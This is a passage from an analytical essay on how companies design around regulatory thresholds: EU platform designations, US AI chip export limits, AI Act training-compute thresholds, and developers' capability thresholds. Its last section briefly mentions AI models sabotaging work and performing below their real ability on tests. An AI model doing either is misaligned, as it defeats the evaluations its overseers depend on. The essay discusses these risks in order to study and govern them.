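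A company's claim that it offers separate products is harder to dismiss when the products really differ. The Commission treated the iPad's operating system as separate from the iPhone's, and the iPad system alone had fewer than 45 million users. The Commission still designated it in April 2024, after an investigation, because the DMA also covers important gateways that fall below its numerical thresholds. This power greatly reduces what a company can gain by successfully splitting a product.

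A company can also try to subtract users it has already counted for another of its services. According to Digital Watch's *EU court annuls Meta Marketplace designation*, the General Court held in June 2026 that Meta's Messenger was a separate service from Facebook, and that the Commission did not have to exclude Messenger users who were also on Facebook from its count.

Meta did win on Marketplace, its service for buying and selling goods. At the end of July 2023, weeks before the Commission's decision, Meta had limited the number of listings. The Commission relied only on data from the previous three years, and the court ruled that it should have taken the change into account. The Commission had already removed Marketplace from its list in April 2025 because the changes had brought it below the business-user threshold, according to Euronews (2026).

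Meta's reasons for the limit are not clear from these accounts. If Meta wanted to avoid the rule, the limit was a real response, since Marketplace ended up with fewer business users. A test based on three past years guards against window dressing because last-minute changes don't affect the result. After this ruling, however, the Commission also has to consider whether a recent change has made the old figures out of date.

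## AI chips designed to fall under export limits

The United States decides which AI chips companies may sell to China based on how fast the chips run. Anyone who buys a chip can test its speed, whereas outsiders can seldom check how many people use a website. Chipmakers have still stayed under the limits by changing their chips.

### What the October 2022 rule measured

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's export-control agency restricted sales to China of the chips that developers use to train advanced AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence, which the agency would normally refuse, for any chip that reached both of these limits:

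- **Processing performance of 4,800.** This is the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chips handle short numbers faster, and the multiplication puts all formats on one scale. A chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.
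- **Link speed of 600 gigabytes per second.** This is how much data the chip can exchange with other chips, in both directions together. Traffic between the chip and its working memory doesn't count.

The speed of the links between chips matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results, and slow links leave those chips idle, waiting for data.

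The rule covered chips that "are programmable to have" the prohibited link speed, so a manufacturer couldn't avoid the rule by slowing a chip with software that the buyer could undo. For both limits, the agency used the highest figure that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure.

### The A800 and H800

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had two products over both limits, the A100 and the newer H100. By November 2022 it was offering Chinese customers the A800, and in 2023 it added the H800. Nvidia's data sheets give these figures:

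| Chip | Processing performance (limit 4,800) | Links between AI chips, GB/s | All connections, GB/s (limit 600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 664 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 464 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 1,028 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 528 |

The last column adds the chip's ordinary connection to the rest of the server, because the limit applied to all inputs and outputs.

A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia could exceed the one on processing. The H800's processing performance was more than three times the limit, but it could be sold without a licence because its links to other chips were slower. Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need but AI training hardly uses.

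Slower links between chips make training less efficient, but engineers can recover part of the loss by rearranging the work so that the chips exchange less data. A year after imposing the limits, the Bureau of Industry and Security reported in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips outside them, which it did not name, offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

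### Why this was lawful

Nvidia's slower links were a real response, meaning that the company changed the chip and not only the reported figures. Nvidia assessed the chip itself, but a false figure would soon have been exposed, because customers who connect thousands of chips measure the links, as do competitors and researchers. An H800 has the same slow links wherever it is tested, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which behaved differently in the laboratory and on the road.

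A chip under either limit did not need this licence, even if its maker had designed it to avoid the requirement. But according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, Washington tightened the rules in 2023, partly to stop companies selling products designed to fall just below the thresholds. That December, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a particular line, she would put it under export controls the next day.

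### Performance per square millimetre

The October 2023 revision removed link speed as a criterion, as the National Law Review notes, and defined processing performance more exactly:

total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the chip's processing units

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of times per second, in trillions, that a chip can multiply two numbers and add a third, which is the basic step of AI arithmetic. The score doubles this figure because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations. A chip that can do 150 trillion of these steps a second on 16-bit numbers scores 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800. If different number formats give different scores, the highest one applies.

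The 4,800 line stayed, and the agency added a second metric:

performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The area includes only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted the density limit to stop buyers from getting round the 4,800 line with a larger number of smaller chips. Suppose a manufacturer cuts a chip with a performance of 16,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres into four. Each piece scores 4,000, which is under the line, but its density is still 20 because performance and area fall in proportion. Splitting does get round a limit on the size of each unit, such as Jerusalem's tax line for flats.

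For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the limits were:

| Total processing performance | Performance density | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | advance notice |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | advance notice |

Advance notice gave the government 25 days to object. Other chips, such as gaming graphics cards, were exempt from these requirements below 4,800 and needed only advance notice above it.

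### The H20 and the RTX 4090 D

Nvidia's next chips for China closely fitted the new limits. The densities here are each chip's performance divided by its published area, which is about 814 square millimetres for the H100 and H20 and 609 for the graphics cards.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Performance density | Memory bandwidth, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 |
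| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | 1,008 |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,707 | 7.7 | 1,008 |

The H20, a data-centre chip, is 1.3 percent below the 2,400 threshold. Its density is under 3.2, so Nvidia did not even need to give advance notice of exports. Nvidia achieved the low density by using a piece of silicon as large as the H100's with most of the arithmetic units switched off, which is an expensive way to make a chip with 15 percent of the H100's performance.

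The RTX 4090 D is a graphics card with 11 percent fewer processing cores than the RTX 4090, which puts its total processing performance 2 percent below the export limit of 4,800. A data-centre chip with the same performance density would have needed a licence, but Nvidia sells this card for gaming. The gaming exemption depends partly on how the seller markets the product, which is a much less exact criterion than processing speed. A buyer can still put many of these cards in servers.

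### What the limits left out

The H20 is faster than the H100 in one respect, memory bandwidth, which is the rate at which a chip reads from its working memory. The 2022 rule explicitly excluded memory traffic, and neither formula in the 2023 rule includes it.

Memory bandwidth matters most when people use a finished model. To produce each new word, or piece of a word, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. An H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes a second, so if the parameters take up 70 gigabytes and the chip serves one user at a time, it can produce at most about 57 pieces a second, against 48 on an H100. The H20's slower arithmetic makes little difference here, because the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory. When a chip serves many users at once or reads a long document, arithmetic matters more and the H100 is faster.

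The export limits counted one aspect of a chip and ignored another, as the hemp limit did with THC. Removing link speed from the limits also let Nvidia restore the fast links it had given up a year earlier. The H20's links run at 900 gigabytes per second, as fast as the H100's and more than twice as fast as the H800's.

### What Chinese developers got from these chips

The best-documented case is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model, it said it had trained the model on 2,048 H800s over 57 days, using about 2.8 million chip-hours. It acknowledged that this total excluded earlier research and experiments. Its engineers had reserved some of each chip's processing units for managing data traffic, to make up for the H800's slower links.

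Dario Amodei, who runs the American competitor Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek's V3 came close to US models seven to ten months older. He favoured strict controls, including a ban on the H20, so he had an interest in the debate, but his estimate suggests that the H800 was a capable chip. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, had told an interviewer in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. The two accounts are compatible because the H800 was good enough to train a strong model, but Chinese companies could not buy as many good chips as they wanted.

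Opinions on the H20 differed more. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated before its release that it would run large language models more than 20 percent faster than the H100. In July 2025 a group of national security experts and former officials urged the government to block it, calling it a potent accelerator of China's AI capabilities. That month Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, dismissed it as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. Both could be right, because Lutnick was judging the chip by its rank among Nvidia's products and the critics were judging it by how well it runs models.

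Chinese progress is an unreliable measure of what the compliant chips could do, because developers had other sources of computing power. Chips rented in foreign data centres supplied an estimated 24 percent of China's AI computing power, according to an Institute for Progress report cited in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that researchers found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that suggest training on Blackwell chips, a newer generation that Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. Some chips also reach China illegally. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology, according to Reuters.

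### When a second metric helps

The revision did reduce the performance of the best Nvidia data-centre chip available to China without a licence, from 15,832 to 2,368, a cut of 85 percent.

The 2022 rule and its revision both used two metrics. The 2022 rule failed because it restricted only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could avoid it by reducing whichever feature was easier to give up. The revision restricted any chip that exceeded the performance limit, and any chip above a minimum performance that exceeded the density limit. Adding a metric leaves less room to design around a rule if exceeding any one limit triggers it, but more room if a product must exceed them all.

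A second trigger would also make it harder to avoid rules based on the total computation used to train a model. Even if nobody can falsify that total, a developer can plan a training run to stay below the threshold. But extra triggers catch more harmless products, so the agency exempted gaming chips from the density limit, which allowed the RTX 4090 D to pass.

### Licences for chips far above the line

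In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. The 2022 rule had given the Bureau of Industry and Security the power to impose such a requirement on a single company where there was a risk that a product would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The European Commission similarly designated the iPad's operating system even though it was below the numerical threshold. Such powers make designing to the published limits less rewarding, but they also make the rules harder to predict. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips and supplies that it could no longer sell as planned.

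The US government reversed course in July 2025 and said it would grant licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October.

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100 but faster memory, at 4,800 gigabytes per second. A January 2026 rule replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for the H200 and other chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and, as a new criterion, a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits are far above the 2023 ones and slightly above what existing products offered.

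Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the main conditions on H200 sales to China. Sales to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers for domestic use, and may not reduce the supply available to those customers. An independent US laboratory must test the chips, and buyers must screen their own customers. Chips that enter the United States on their way to China also incur a 25 percent tariff.

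US approval did not guarantee that chips would reach China. Washington approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data cited by Reuters. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first H200s to enter China under Beijing's own import licences arrived in August, and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, did not explain why or say whether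 the halt was permanent.

A rule that took effect in November 2026 sets a new threshold for rented computing power. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know provides, or intends to provide, Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million in combined total processing performance. That is about 758 H200s, or a little over a third of the cluster that trained DeepSeek's V3. Operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing the chips between sites, because the total includes linked data centres.

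A Chinese company could presumably rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. It would struggle to train one large model that way, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly over slow connections. Running a finished model for many separate users doesn't require this, so the threshold probably restricts training more than everyday use.

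## Training-compute thresholds for AI models

Export rules limit how fast a chip may be, while several laws on AI models set thresholds based on training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Supporters of this measure argue that companies would find it hard to manipulate because large training runs need thousands of chips, cost a great deal and take months to plan.

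### Where the duties begin

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, since August 2025. The European Commission interprets the Act in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), under which a model that generates text or speech, or makes images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. Its provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

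The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times as much, has "high-impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. Developers reserve their chips in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before the main training run starts.

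A provider can try to show that its model is an exception because it doesn't match the most advanced models. The Commission expects that standard to rise over time, so a model slightly above 10²⁵ should have a better case each year. But the provider has the burden of proof, the duties apply while the Commission decides, and safety measures the provider has added don't count in its favor.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It used a similar power to bring the iPad's operating system under the Digital Markets Act. A panel of 60 independent experts can prompt a designation by sending the Commission an alert.

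California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its training-compute threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. The total includes compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, uses the same compute threshold.

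### Whether the EU figure has changed

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure through a delegated act, without a full new law, and according to its *General FAQ* it must do so when technological developments require it. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April 2026, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to an update.

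The European Commission still gave 10²⁵ in its online answers for companies later that month. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, but the rules for general-purpose models continued as planned, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission announced no new figure when it began enforcing the rules in August.

It is harder to find out which models are officially above the threshold. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets (text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). Some compliance websites reported designations in 2026. But neither the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) nor its *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) names a notified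 or designated model, so those reports remain unconfirmed.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Commission had sent questions about safety to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

### A month on 10,000 chips

The Commission's guidelines offer two ways to estimate a total. One starts from the hardware:

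C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the top speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that speed that the training actually uses. U is well below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. The Commission puts the H100's top speed at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so the result depends on U:

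| Average use of the chips' top speed | Training compute | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.77 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 40% | 1.03 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 50% | 1.28 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The run crosses the threshold at about 39 percent, so a developer who expects 35 percent and gets 42 will exceed it unexpectedly. Because this can happen, developers below the threshold are asked in the guidelines to keep monitoring their totals.

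The other method starts from the model. For a standard large language model it is approximately

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting repeats. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. An invented model with 200 billion parameters and 8 trillion tokens comes to 0.96 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It would cross the threshold at about 8.3 trillion tokens.

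A developer can therefore decide in advance whether a model will cross the threshold. A model that would land just above it can be trained on 4 percent less data and be almost as good. Training on less data to stay below the threshold would be a real response, as Nvidia's slower chips were.

### An error margin on both sides of the line

Providers may use any method to estimate training compute, as long as the estimate is "in the providers' best judgement, accurate within an overall error margin of 30%". They must document their assumptions and give the total to two significant figures in any notification.

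The margin is reasonable for a forecast but wide compared with the differences that matter near a threshold. A developer that honestly estimates 0.95 × 10²⁵ could have a true total of up to 1.24 × 10²⁵, and the guidelines contain no instruction to report the upper end. Uncertainty under the compute guidelines therefore favours the developer, at least until the Commission asks questions, whereas the uncertainty in Zalando's user count worked against the company.

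Developers can also choose how to estimate their training compute. An estimate based on chip usage can include work done only to save memory, such as recalculating intermediate results, which the guidelines allow developers to leave out. An estimate based on parameters and tokens never includes this work. A developer whose two estimates fall on either side of 10²⁵ could report the lower one without writing anything false.

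Unlike the American score for chips, the EU guidelines count every operation equally, whether it uses long or short numbers. Developers therefore can't halve their EU total by switching to shorter numbers.

### Who else has the records

Training compute has advantages as a regulatory measure. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the training compute of AI models, noted in a 2025 article with Google DeepMind's policy writers that developers decide roughly how much compute to use before training, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and regulators can compare it between companies. These points are a concession, because Google DeepMind is subject to compute-based rules and the article is mostly critical of them.

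The cost also keeps most companies far from the threshold. Training a model at 10²⁵ FLOP costs tens of millions of euros, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. The example above takes 7.2 million chip-hours, or $18 million at an illustrative rent of $2.50 per chip-hour. Nobody spends that much by accident, and it leaves evidence with other companies:

- If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider has a bill for the chip-hours.
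- Nvidia and its distributors know roughly how many chips they have sold to whom.
- An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them could use about 5 gigawatt-hours in a month, before cooling. The electricity supplier's meter would record that.

These records are useful for showing that a company had too few chips or too little power to train a very large model. They are much less useful for a company with plenty of both, because a large developer uses the same chips to run experiments, serve customers and train several models, and a bill or an electricity meter covers all of it together. Only the developer's own logs show how many chip-hours went into one model. Google and some other large developers also own their data centres, so no outside landlord has billing records for them.

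Providers of general-purpose models must document energy use, but these figures can't always serve as an independent check on compute. A provider that doesn't know the energy figure may estimate it from the computing resources it used, and the Commission plans to make its own estimates in the same way. Any error in the compute figure would carry over into these estimates.

The documentation rules also have a gap just below the threshold. Most providers must record the computing resources they used and show the record to the Commission on request, but providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk. The provider of an open model slightly below 10²⁵ therefore does not have to keep the record that would show it was below. The public can still count the model's parameters, which are one of the two inputs to the second formula.

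Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold, the Commission can still designate the model. Employees can report violations through a confidential channel, which could matter a lot here because engineers know how long a training run lasted.

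The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That is probably enough to examine the compute totals of about ten companies closely, if they cooperate. Bertuzzi (2026) reported that, a little over four months before the fining powers began, an official at the office said larger providers had been hesitant to share information. The complaint was about information in general, including summaries of training data, and there is no sign that any provider gave a false compute total.

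The Commission was able to overrule Stripchat's user count because a web-traffic firm had published its own estimates. The closest equivalent for AI models is Epoch AI's database, whose estimates are far less precise.

### What the total leaves out

The EU total is supposed to include all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. The guidelines then list exceptions:

| Computation | Included in the EU total? |
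|---|---|
| The main training run, and later training by the same provider | Yes |
| Generating private training data with an AI model, including data the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger model from which this one learns | No |
| Training separate models that score answers during training | No |
| Research and failed experiments | No |
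| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |

Some of these exceptions are sensible. A developer often can't tell whether public text came from a person or a machine. If safety tests counted toward the threshold, a developer close to it would have a reason to test less.

The exception for larger models is the most important. In distillation, developers train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", which produces a better model than the same amount of ordinary training would. An early example cited by Epoch AI is DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. Suppose a teacher takes 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, its student 0.6 × 10²⁵, and generating the student's private training data 0.1 × 10²⁵. The student's total is 0.7 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold, although much of its ability comes from a model trained with five times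 the threshold.

If the company also sells the teacher, it must notify the Commission of that model. If it keeps the teacher to itself, whether it must notify is less clear, because the rules apply to models on the EU market. Under the guidelines, a model is on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential for a product it provides to others, but the examples don't settle whether training a student is such a process. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million, however few FLOP it took. Lawmakers later amended the act to bring it closer to California's.

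Distillation alone is not evidence of avoidance, because developers would have reason to distill models even if there were no threshold. Small models are faster and cheaper to run, and Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models partly by distilling them from a larger one.

Computation that counts toward a threshold can also differ greatly in how much it improves a model. Reasoning training rewards a model for working through problems step by step. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which it believes OpenAI built from GPT-4o by adding reasoning training that used less than 10 percent as much computation as the original run. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions, and o1 scored 77 percent. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer before answering. Epoch thinks the same amount of extra ordinary training would have made almost no difference.

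A training total doesn't include the computation used each time somebody runs the model, whether for thinking or for tools such as web search or a programming environment. A model can therefore become much more capable after its developer has finished counting training compute.

Reasoning training also weakens the claim that developers know a model's total training compute in advance. It was a small share of the total in 2024, but Epoch AI reported that it was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while the main training runs grew four- or fivefold a year. Reasoning training can't keep growing that fast for long once it makes up most of the total, but a developer that adds a lot of it after release may pass a threshold it didn't expect to reach.

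The AI Act is slightly unclear about such later training. One of its recitals, which help to interpret the law, refers to computation "prior to deployment", but under the Commission's guidelines, providers should monitor the total throughout the model's life. Every version that a provider develops from one main training run also counts as the same model, which stops the provider from splitting one model into several releases that each stay below the threshold. The guidelines aren't binding, though, and the EU's Court of Justice would have the final say.

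When another company does the later training, it normally becomes responsible for the modified model only if it adds more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and an independent company adds 0.25 × 10²⁵. The resulting model took 1.15 × 10²⁵, but the addition is less than a third of the original, so neither company would have to notify the Commission. The one-third rule spares thousands of small firms that adapt existing models, but it is only indicative, so the Commission could decide otherwise in a particular case. If the second company were working on the first one's behalf, its computation would count towards the first company's total.

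### Looking for models just below the line

The number of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has grown quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first, in March 2023, and by June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 from 12 developers. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the threshold by the end of 2028. The threshold hasn't stopped companies from training large models, but these counts don't show whether other companies have stopped just short of it.

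Companies are most likely to keep a model below the threshold if their largest model is close to 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that already has a model well above it has staff and procedures for complying, so one more regulated model adds little cost. The most advanced developers can't stay below the threshold for long without falling behind. At the growth rate of frontier training runs, a leading developer goes from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in about a year and a half.

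According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI had found that reasoning training improved a smaller model more efficiently than a larger main run would have, and had not had time to apply the method at the larger scale. Regulatory thresholds are a poor explanation for the drop, because GPT-5 was almost certainly still above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, California's governor did not sign SB 53 until September 2025, and a federal reporting rule at 10²⁶ had ended in January 2025.

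The public data aren't precise enough to show whether bunching occurs more generally. Most leading developers no longer publish their training compute, so Epoch AI infers it from clues such as the number of chips, the training time and the model's performance. Even for estimates it calls "confident", it allows for an error of up to a factor of three in either direction, so a model with a true total of 0.9 × 10²⁵ could appear anywhere from 0.3 to 2.7 × 10²⁵. On a logarithmic scale, that range is about 20 times as wide as the band between 0.9 and 1.0 × 10²⁵ where bunching would show, so the errors would hide even a very steep spike.

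Epoch AI also leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU total includes if the data is private. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, this equalled about a quarter of the compute used in the main training run. A model could therefore be below 10²⁵ in Epoch's database but above it under EU law.

Even with better estimates of training compute, there would be too few models for the bunching method, since only a few dozen are anywhere near 10²⁵ FLOP. The counterfactual distribution would also be hard to estimate, because the typical size of a training run changes so much each year.

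The Commission's records would be more precise, but companies notify it only of models above the threshold, just as the EPA's chemical register covers only sites above its limits. To look for a spike just below the threshold, the AI Office would have to request documentation for models below it. The best opportunity to detect bunching may come if the Commission raises the threshold. If companies have been deliberately staying below the current one, some should soon train larger models, up to the new limit, as Colombian officials adjusted their purchases each time the procurement limit moved.

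### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for compute thresholds in 2024. They argued that training compute correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, is easy to measure, is hard to get around, and is known before the model's release. They proposed using it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not as a measure of danger. Regulators and developers would then use other evidence, such as tests of dangerous capabilities, to decide which safeguards a model needs.

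Sara Hooker, who then ran the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models often outperform larger ones, so a fixed threshold soon covers the wrong models. She recommended thresholds that change over time, combined with other measures of risk. Cohere had a commercial interest in light rules for smaller developers, but later evidence has supported her point about smaller models, since distillation and reasoning training both let a model trained with modest total compute do what once required much more.

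That evidence weakens the case for using compute as a measure of risk more than the case for using it as a filter. If a filter catches a harmless model, the provider has extra work and may have to argue for an exemption, but if it misses a dangerous one, that model may go unexamined. The threshold should therefore be set low, and the complaint that 10²⁵ now catches too many models is less serious than the possibility that it misses dangerous ones.

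The disagreement depends largely on where new dangerous abilities appear. Epoch AI expects the most advanced capabilities to keep arising in the models trained with the most compute. If so, a threshold catches an ability when it first appears. But models trained with less compute, perhaps below the threshold, often reach the same level later. A threshold therefore works well if the main worry is being surprised by a new ability, but if the worry is how many people can get hold of it, the threshold fails once the ability becomes widespread.

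In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of models, with a trigger such as annual spending on AI research and development. This would cover all of a large company's models, including distilled ones that fall below a compute threshold. The trigger would also be hard to avoid, because few companies would cut their whole research budget to escape safety rules, though they could argue about which spending counts as AI research. But it would miss a small company that distils a capable model from someone else's.

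California's law combines the two approaches, but its heaviest duties apply only to developers that exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds. As with the 2022 chip rule, staying under either threshold is enough to avoid them.

The Commission could use its power to designate smaller models to catch some of those that the compute threshold misses. To do so, officials would need to know what these models can do, and much of that evidence comes from developers' own tests.

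## Dangerous-capability thresholds that AI developers assess themselves

Several AI developers have set their own capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Unlike training compute, an ability such as helping someone build a weapon has no unit, so the developer also has to decide what counts as evidence of it. Sixteen companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to define such thresholds, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025). The companies agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached one.

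### Who sets the threshold and who judges the model

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two main capability levels. A model is "High" in an area such as biology or cybersecurity if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets four thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026):

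- CB-1: the model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe.
- CB-2: the model can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind.
- High-stakes misalignment: people rely on the model so much, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely.
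- Automated research: the model can replace Anthropic's researchers and engineers, or AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress.

Most of the work of applying these thresholds happens inside the company.

| Task | Who does it at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Writing the thresholds | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them |
| Choosing and running the tests | Anthropic's staff, with outside experts for some tests |
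| Judging a new model | The Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Judging overall risk, every three to six months | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Paying for the safeguards | Anthropic |

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of the policy. Before changing a threshold, the board must also consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint some of Anthropic's directors.

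Safeguards cost money to build and annoy customers whose harmless requests they block. If a developer wrongly decides that a model is below a threshold, most of the resulting harm falls on other people, much as a bank's creditors bear the losses that exceed its capital.

### The inability argument

Developers often show that a model is below a threshold with an inability argument, which is a case that the model is safe to release because it lacks the ability to cause the harm in question. The argument has three steps:

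1. To cause the harm, a person would need a certain kind of help.
2. A model that could give this help would do well on certain tests.
3. The model did badly on those tests, so it can't give the help.

A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not bring it out. Bringing it out, which developers call elicitation, can involve giving the model tools, letting it reason at length or taking the best of many attempts. A model that solves a task in 10 percent of its attempts has a 43 percent chance of failing eight times in a row (0.9⁸), but a user who tries 50 times is almost certain to succeed at least once. A developer that wants a low score can get one by stopping early, without falsifying anything. A maker of wall panels, by contrast, has an incentive to keep testing until a sample passes.

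In an October 2024 entry in its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, though it thought it unlikely that the tests had seriously underestimated the models' abilities. Testers also have to check separately whether a model is performing below its real ability.

Arguments that a model lacks a dangerous capability get weaker as models improve, because the tests become too easy. Anthropic used to give its models a set of AI research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them could not speed up research much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the tests run before the model's release in June, reports that Mythos 5 passed the top human benchmark on all but one task. Anthropic no longer relies on these tasks. It had already written in February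 that ruling out its threshold for automated research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release that month's model but thought the process behind the decision was breaking down.

A high score on such tests does not prove that a model has crossed a threshold either. When the tests can no longer show whether it has, the developer must decide whether to treat the model as having crossed it.

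### Mythos 5 and the CB-2 threshold

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but did not cross the CB-2 threshold. It said the model was close to the threshold and that the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

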